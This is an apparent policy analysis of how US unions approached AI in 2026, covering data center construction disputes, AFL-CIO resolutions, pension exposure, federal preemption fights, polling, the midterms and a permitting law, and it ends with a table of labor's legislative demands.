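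Turner's side has the better argument about solidarity. If AI eliminates large numbers of office jobs, one group of union members will have built the machines that replaced another. The Real News quotes a similar objection to trading many long-term jobs for "a short-term infusion of good, union paying jobs". But a pause on new buildings would not stop existing software, such as a hospital's staffing software, which can run without a new campus in Michigan.

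A moratorium could still help nurses and office workers indirectly. AI companies badly want to build, so Congress could make them accept workplace protections first. The bill provides for this bargain, since construction could resume once safeguards existed. This seems the best argument for the bill, though construction workers would lose work during a delay that would mostly benefit other people.

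Jacobin suggests that construction unions could use their bargaining power to make demands on AI companies about safety, job protection and the distribution of profits. NABTU could, for example, ask OpenAI to pay for retraining office workers as a condition of its political support. The announcements of its agreements with OpenAI include nothing like this. According to IBEW's *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026), the electricians' union does want data center owners to pay enough to protect other customers from higher electricity bills, which helps households but not people whose jobs are at risk.

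### What the AFL-CIO's convention decided

The AFL-CIO's June 2026 convention in Minneapolis easily passed *Resolution 7* (2026), a long statement on jobs that covered both AI and data centers. The federation's Executive Council had submitted the resolution.

On AI, delegates adopted the federation's eight priorities from October 2025 and promised a campaign to put them into practice. The campaign has three aims:

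- Guardrails: every state should pass laws to protect people from AI, at work and elsewhere.
- Guarantees: government, employers and technology companies should share responsibility for a stronger safety net.
- Growth: employers should bargain over the development of AI as well as its use, and workers should share in the gains.

The federation demands union labor to build, operate, secure and maintain data centers. It wants owners to conserve energy and water, pay their fair share of the costs, and disclose more about their projects. It also wants states that offer tax breaks to attach labor standards and be able to recover the money if a company violates them.

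The resolution does not mention a moratorium. In its passage on electricity prices, the AFL-CIO opposes "false solutions that throttle much-needed investment in the power sector", a phrase that could include a moratorium. Chrissy Lynch, the Massachusetts labor leader, told Axios at the convention that she did not support the moratorium and that hospitals and universities would need the new data centers.

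In the resolution's AI passage, the federation says working people should decide "how and whether" companies develop and deploy AI, but in the data center passage, it assumes that construction will continue and sets conditions for it. If office workers decided against a technology, it is unclear whether union electricians should still build the data centers to run it.

Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, thought the resolution fell short. She told Bloomberg Law that all the unions needed to meet in one room and discuss how AI affects their sectors. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler had said in April that people were presenting a "false choice" between workers and communities. She is right about electricity bills, because a company can pay for its own power and still employ union electricians. Her argument is weaker on job losses, since a fair electricity price would not help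 someone who had lost their job to AI.

### Pension money in AI companies

Unions whose members will never work on a data center may still have a financial interest in AI. Randazzo's *The Many Ways A.I. Will Reshape Pensions* reports that state and local pension plans, which cover many teachers and other public employees, have 8% to 10% of their assets in about 50 AI-related companies. InvestmentNews' *Public pensions still $1.13T short despite best funded status since 2009* (2026) estimates those holdings at about $513 billion to $642 billion.

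The true exposure is probably higher, because these totals leave out private investments and many shares that outside managers hold. When the staff of Los Angeles County's $94 billion fund included private companies, they put its exposure at 8% to 19%. At the top of that range, if AI companies lost half their value, the fund would lose about 9.5% of its assets, or roughly $9 billion.

These are government plans, not funds that unions run. Many construction workers, for instance, belong to plans that unions and employers manage jointly, and there seems to be no comparable total for those. They may hold many of the same shares, since AI companies now make up a large part of the stock market, but their exposure could be higher or lower.

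Pensions probably do little to determine what unions say about AI. Pension funds are exposed to AI mostly because they own shares in the largest companies, not because they decided to bet on it. Public employees usually have a legal right to their pensions, so taxpayers would bear much of any loss first. And a worker who expects to lose a job next year has little reason to support AI to make a pension fund slightly safer.

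### Do the divisions explain who signed the declaration?

The Tech Institute signed the declaration, but the AFL-CIO itself did not, and neither appears to have publicly explained why. Disagreement about AI among the federation's unions is a possible reason, but no source confirms it. Mills Rodrigo's analysis of labor's divisions does not mention the declaration.

The inference has some merit. Mills Rodrigo cites "internal disunity" to explain why federation leaders have been reluctant to join the opposition to data centers, and the same caution could have applied here. The timing also fits, since NABTU was probably finishing its agreement with OpenAI while the coalition was collecting signatures. If the federation had signed an attack on the "race to replace" that week, it might have embarrassed its construction unions.

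The federation has still used harsh language about AI companies. In April, Shuler called the race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous", Axios reported. In June, the convention accused "Big Tech billionaires" of "dangerous profiteering" in a resolution that passed easily despite the presence of construction unions. The declaration has no principle on data centers, and its prohibition on superintelligence threatens electricians much less immediately than a ban on data center construction would.

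The list of signers does not follow the divide over data centers either. The nurses' and office workers' unions had clear interests in signing, yet neither was on the April list. The AFT signed, though it does not support the moratorium and takes money from AI companies. Its president had talked with Max Tegmark for months, and that contact with FLI explains the AFT's signature better than its interests do.

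The Tech Institute handles technology policy and had sent a staff member to New Orleans, so it could have signed the declaration as a matter of routine, without anyone asking the member unions. Disagreement among those unions may have given the federation's leaders another reason to leave the declaration to the institute, but only an account from those leaders could show whether it did.

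## From the declaration to laws and elections

The declaration could not change any law by itself, so its value to labor depends partly on what the signers did next. Much of labor's work on AI in 2026 would have happened anyway, because the AFL-CIO had published its priorities and set up a task force on state laws in 2025. Better evidence of the declaration's influence would be a union citing it, adopting one of its principles, or working with a signer for the first time.

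### The Workers First AI Summit

On 26 March 2026, 22 days after the declaration came out, the AFL-CIO and its Tech Institute held the Workers First AI Summit for workers, lawmakers and policy experts. The federation's short account of the summit, *This Is How We Build A Future That Works* (2026), presents it as a follow-up to the October priorities. It lists all eight priorities but does not mention the declaration.

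AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler and the Tech Institute's director, Lauren McFerran, spoke at the summit. Shuler urged the audience to find "unconventional partnerships" and "build that big coalition we need". That description fits the declaration's coalition, but it also fits the summit's attendees, who included corporate representatives. FLI had kept the big AI companies out of its New Orleans meeting, but the AFL-CIO has more reason to invite employers because its unions must negotiate contracts with them. A speaker may have mentioned the declaration in remarks that the account left out, but the federation clearly built the summit around its own agenda.

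### The letter to Congress

The letter that the Tech Institute helped lead that spring asks Congress for a national baseline of protection from AI, with "a core focus on workers' rights and livelihoods". States could still go further. The letter also warns against a law too rigid to keep up with new tools. It praises bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labor market data, and urges a new House Democratic commission on AI to listen to members who know labor policy.

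The letter is less specific than the AFL-CIO's priorities. It sets no notice period or penalty, and although it says employers have too much power in the labor market, it never mentions collective bargaining. The declaration also omits bargaining, but including it might have driven away conservative signers, while the letter's signers were mostly unions and progressive groups. Broad coalitions may therefore leave bargaining out even when none of their members object to it.

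By 7 May the letter had 42 signers, according to the Economic Policy Institute. They included the AFT, the Service Employees International Union, the food and commercial workers' union and the Writers Guild of America West. No construction union signed in its own name, and neither did SAG-AFTRA, which had welcomed the White House's AI framework in March. The letter attacks that framework as a favor to "tech oligarchs". Two of the declaration's three labor signers had therefore signed a letter opposing a policy that the third, SAG-AFTRA, had praised.

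The text does not mention superintelligence or loss of control, so when FLI added its name after submission, it was supporting labor's agenda rather than its own. This is the clearest sign that labor and FLI supported each other after March. It does not prove that the declaration led FLI to sign, because two other groups that campaign on AI safety, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, were among the original signers.

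Randi Weingarten of the AFT moved toward the safety campaigners' position. In September she wrote that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. Unlike labor leaders' earlier "existential" warnings, this one was plainly about human extinction. The July break-in at Hugging Face and her contact with FLI may have influenced her.

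### Federal preemption

Federal preemption means that a national law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters to labor because unions have won most of their AI laws in the states. The letter asks for federal legislation to be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could add protections instead of being limited to the federal ones. For example, if Congress required a person to review every dismissal that software recommended, California could also make employers explain the decision.

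In 2025, the House voted to bar states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The ban made an exception for laws that made AI easier to use, according to PolitiFact, so a state could have encouraged AI but not restricted it. Software that selects employees for dismissal is an automated decision system, so the ban would probably have covered California's No Robo Bosses law. A Senate committee then proposed tying the ban to a $42 billion program for broadband access, which would have put pressure on states that wanted the money. The full Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

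Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again by November 2025, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Congress declined a second time, and in December President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president generally cannot cancel a state law alone, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal move toward preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The White House followed the order with its legislative framework in March 2026.

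The next proposals offered some federal regulation in exchange for preempting state laws. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override some state laws (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026) for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to DLA Piper (2026), the two representatives argued that AI companies build a system in one state and people use it in all 50. This is a good argument for national rules on building and testing advanced models, but a weaker one for national rules on dismissals, because an employer already has to follow the employment law of each state where it has staff.

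Weingarten and Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, rejected the draft, as the AFL-CIO had. An AI safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Labor and safety campaigners could therefore oppose the same bill for different reasons, and a stronger bill might divide them.

A draft Senate bill from September would give AI companies a duty of care, which would legally require them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The power to block a model is close to what the declaration calls for with the most dangerous systems, and no state could use it as effectively as the federal government. A safety campaigner might think that power is worth the loss of some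 state laws.

A union would have to weigh that gain against its own losses. If Congress passed a three-year override in the summer of 2027 that covered employment, California could not enforce the No Robo Bosses law, which takes effect that July, until 2030. A narrower override could apply only to state rules on building advanced models and leave workplace laws in force. By signing the letter, FLI has sided with labor on this question for now. The declaration does not say whether Congress or the states should write the rules.

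Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mix of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. That would be a gain for labor if the standard set a minimum that states could exceed, but a serious loss if it blocked stricter state laws.

### The AFL-CIO's poll

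In May the AFL-CIO published a survey of 1,200 working people about the protections its priorities call for. It worked with David Binder Research, a polling firm that mostly serves Democrats, and presumably paid for the survey. More than nine in ten respondents supported most of the protections, according to the AFL-CIO's press release, *New Polling*.

Only 7% of those currently working said their employer had disclosed how or when AI monitored them, and 70% said it had not. The federation treats this as a failure by employers. Some of the 70% may work for companies that have no AI monitoring to disclose.

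When asked who was most likely to protect workers from AI, independents chose unions more than four times as often as the Democratic Party and more than five times as often as the Republican Party. Employers ranked second, ahead of both parties. The question favors unions, since their purpose is to protect workers, and the AFL-CIO had an interest in the answer.

The release does not print the questions or show whether respondents heard any argument against the protections, whereas FLI's February poll gave voters an opposing statement to choose. The AFL-CIO also combined its survey with focus groups and with polls by Data for Progress, a progressive organization. The release says more than three in four workers supported every protection, yet it describes support for transparency, human oversight and worker voice as "above 72%". The numbers probably come from different surveys. They are good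 evidence that these protections are popular, but they are less reliable as a measure of the exact level of support.

Neither organization tested the other's program. FLI asked voters about the declaration's principles, and the AFL-CIO asked workers about its own.

### AI in the midterm elections

Shuler said on 28 April that organized labor would make AI guardrails a key issue in the midterms (Ryan, 2026, *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says*). In the press release on the poll, she said every candidate would have to choose between workers and "the billionaires and Big Tech".

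It is hard to tell how much labor did to carry this out. Unions do not appear to have published what they spent on AI as a campaign issue, and a figure would be hard to interpret because unions usually also consider wages, health care and labor law when they endorse a candidate. The clearest use of an endorsement was the California labor leaders' warning to Governor Newsom. It concerned 2028, not the midterms, and gave them influence over someone who could sign or veto their bills within months.

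Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, including on job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills that they blamed on data centers. Data centers were an awkward issue for the AFL-CIO. Local opponents won several ballot measures, but Mills Rodrigo argues that the labor movement cannot benefit from their success while its unions disagree about building data centers.

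*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis by the publication Transformer, found little sign that AI had determined votes outside some local contests and ballot measures. But the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favored safety rules did well, which may make politicians less afraid of the industry's money. This would help labor even if unions had little to do with those results.

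None of these accounts describes the declaration as a factor in the elections. As a charity, the Tech Institute had to stay out of the elections, but unions could have used the text to question candidates. There is no sign that they did so widely.

### The permitting law that divided unions

The first big test after the election came before the new Congress met. On 1 December the House passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 249 votes to 176, and Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The law affects AI by making it easier to build data centers and the power plants, pipelines and transmission lines that supply them, but it does not regulate how companies develop or use AI.

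The new law mainly changes the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's effects and hear from the public before they approve it. These reviews often take five years or more. The law shortens the deadlines, exempts projects with limited federal involvement and generally gives opponents 150 days to challenge an approval in court, according to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), an Associated Press story. It is also meant to make data centers pay for the energy they use.

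Suppose a federal agency approves a gas pipeline to serve a new data center, and a nearby town thinks the agency ignored the risk to its water. The town must sue within about five months. According to the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), even if the town proved the review was unlawful, the court could not stop the work on that ground alone while the agency corrected its mistake. By the time the agency finished, the company might have built much of the pipeline. Data centers on private land often need no NEPA review, so the law will probably help them mostly by speeding up their power supply.

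The AFL-CIO and the building trades supported the bill. The International Brotherhood of Boilermakers' *Boilermakers Union applauds passage of Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) predicts more jobs for skilled workers. The AFL-CIO's support is consistent with its convention resolution, but that resolution had avoided the question of a moratorium. The federation had to take a position on the bill, and it sided with the construction unions.

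Several other unions opposed the bill, including National Nurses United and the National Education Association, the country's largest teachers' union, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA*. The ILWU, which is outside the AFL-CIO, objected that the bill would let developers build data centers on public land. Three senators had proposed an amendment to prohibit data centers in national forests and on land that the Interior Department manages, but the bill did not include it.

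Nelson's letter for the flight attendants, who belong to the AFL-CIO, was more conciliatory. She supported changes to permitting law and asked Congress to write a better bill in 2027. It would set federal minimum standards for jobs and the environment and let communities negotiate locally for more. The spring letter had proposed the same approach to AI laws, with a federal minimum and freedom to exceed it.

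In October, 185 environmental and community organizations made a broader case against the bill, calling it a "massive power grab by Big Tech and the fossil fuel industry" in NYPIRG's *Oppose the Permitting Reform Data Center Power Grab* (2026). They pointed out that companies were developing more than 189 gigawatts of gas generation specifically for data centers, up from about 4 gigawatts in early 2024. On 30 November, protesters gathered at the Brooklyn office of Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. Jeffries and 164 other Democrats voted against the bill, while 46 voted for it, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026).

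Opponents also warned of job losses, and Johnson writes that faster construction threatens "millions, if not tens of millions of jobs". Nobody can yet reliably estimate those losses. The construction jobs are more certain, which may be one reason their supporters prevailed inside the AFL-CIO.

Nelson and the ILWU complained that companies were overriding communities, but neither letter mentions the declaration's principle that major transitions need democratic support. That principle could have supported their complaint, though it would not have settled the argument, since an elected Congress passed the law.

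### What the new Congress may take up

WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas, when Democrats take control in January 2027. Subpoenas could be particularly useful to unions because a committee could demand an AI company's internal forecasts of job losses, or an employer's records of which positions it decided not to fill. Unions normally can't obtain either from a company where they have no members. The House Democratic commission that the spring letter addressed will also matter more once its party controls the committees.

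Collecting data on job losses may be the easiest measure to pass, because both parties have proposed versions of it. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would make certain companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reported that the House draft from June includes new programs to forecast workforce changes. Such reports would help researchers but do little for the 300 dismissed employees in the earlier example, because the company would report to the government without giving its workers advance notice.

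Stronger bargaining rights are further off. Trump can veto any bill, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto without Republican help. Supporters of the PRO Act, like those of the NO FAKES Act, will have to reintroduce their bill in January unless the old Congress passes it first.

### Labor's demands in December 2026

Most of labor's legislative gains came in California, where the campaign began before the declaration. The declaration may have helped unions find allies, but no law in the table below can be traced to it. The last column lists the declaration's closest principle to each entry, to show where the other signers would have a reason to help.

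| Demand | Status | Details | Nearest principle in the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of dismissals | Enacted in California | Takes effect in July 2027; does not cover hiring, pay or schedules | Meaningful Human Control |
| Limits on AI surveillance at work | Enacted in California | Bans it in bathrooms and for predicting emotions | Psychological Privacy, though only for "users" |
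| Company liability for AI harm | Partly enacted | California bars companies from blaming an autonomous system; a federal duty of care exists only in drafts | Developer Liability; No Liability Shield |
| Data centers pay for their energy | Enacted | Part of the permitting law that Trump signed on 3 December | None |
| National right over digital replicas | Pending | A Senate committee approved the NO FAKES Act in June | None |
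| Stronger bargaining rights | Pending | Congress has not passed the PRO Act | None |
| Notice to unions before public employers adopt AI | Vetoed in California | Would have required 45 days | Democratic Authority |
| Protection for health workers who override AI | Vetoed in California | A weaker law protects clinicians' independent judgment | Human Control Is Non-Negotiable |
| Advance notice of AI job cuts | Not enacted | Blackburn's draft would require reports to the government only | None |
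| Income support and retraining | Not enacted | Labor's allies propose better unemployment insurance | Shared Prosperity |
| Consent and payment for AI training | Not enacted | Courts are deciding case by case whether training is fair use | None |
| Workers' role in publicly funded AI research | No known bill | The AFL-CIO has not published a detailed proposal | None |
| No federal override of state AI laws | Unresolved | Congress has rejected two attempts, but newer drafts remain | No Corporate Welfare, arguably |
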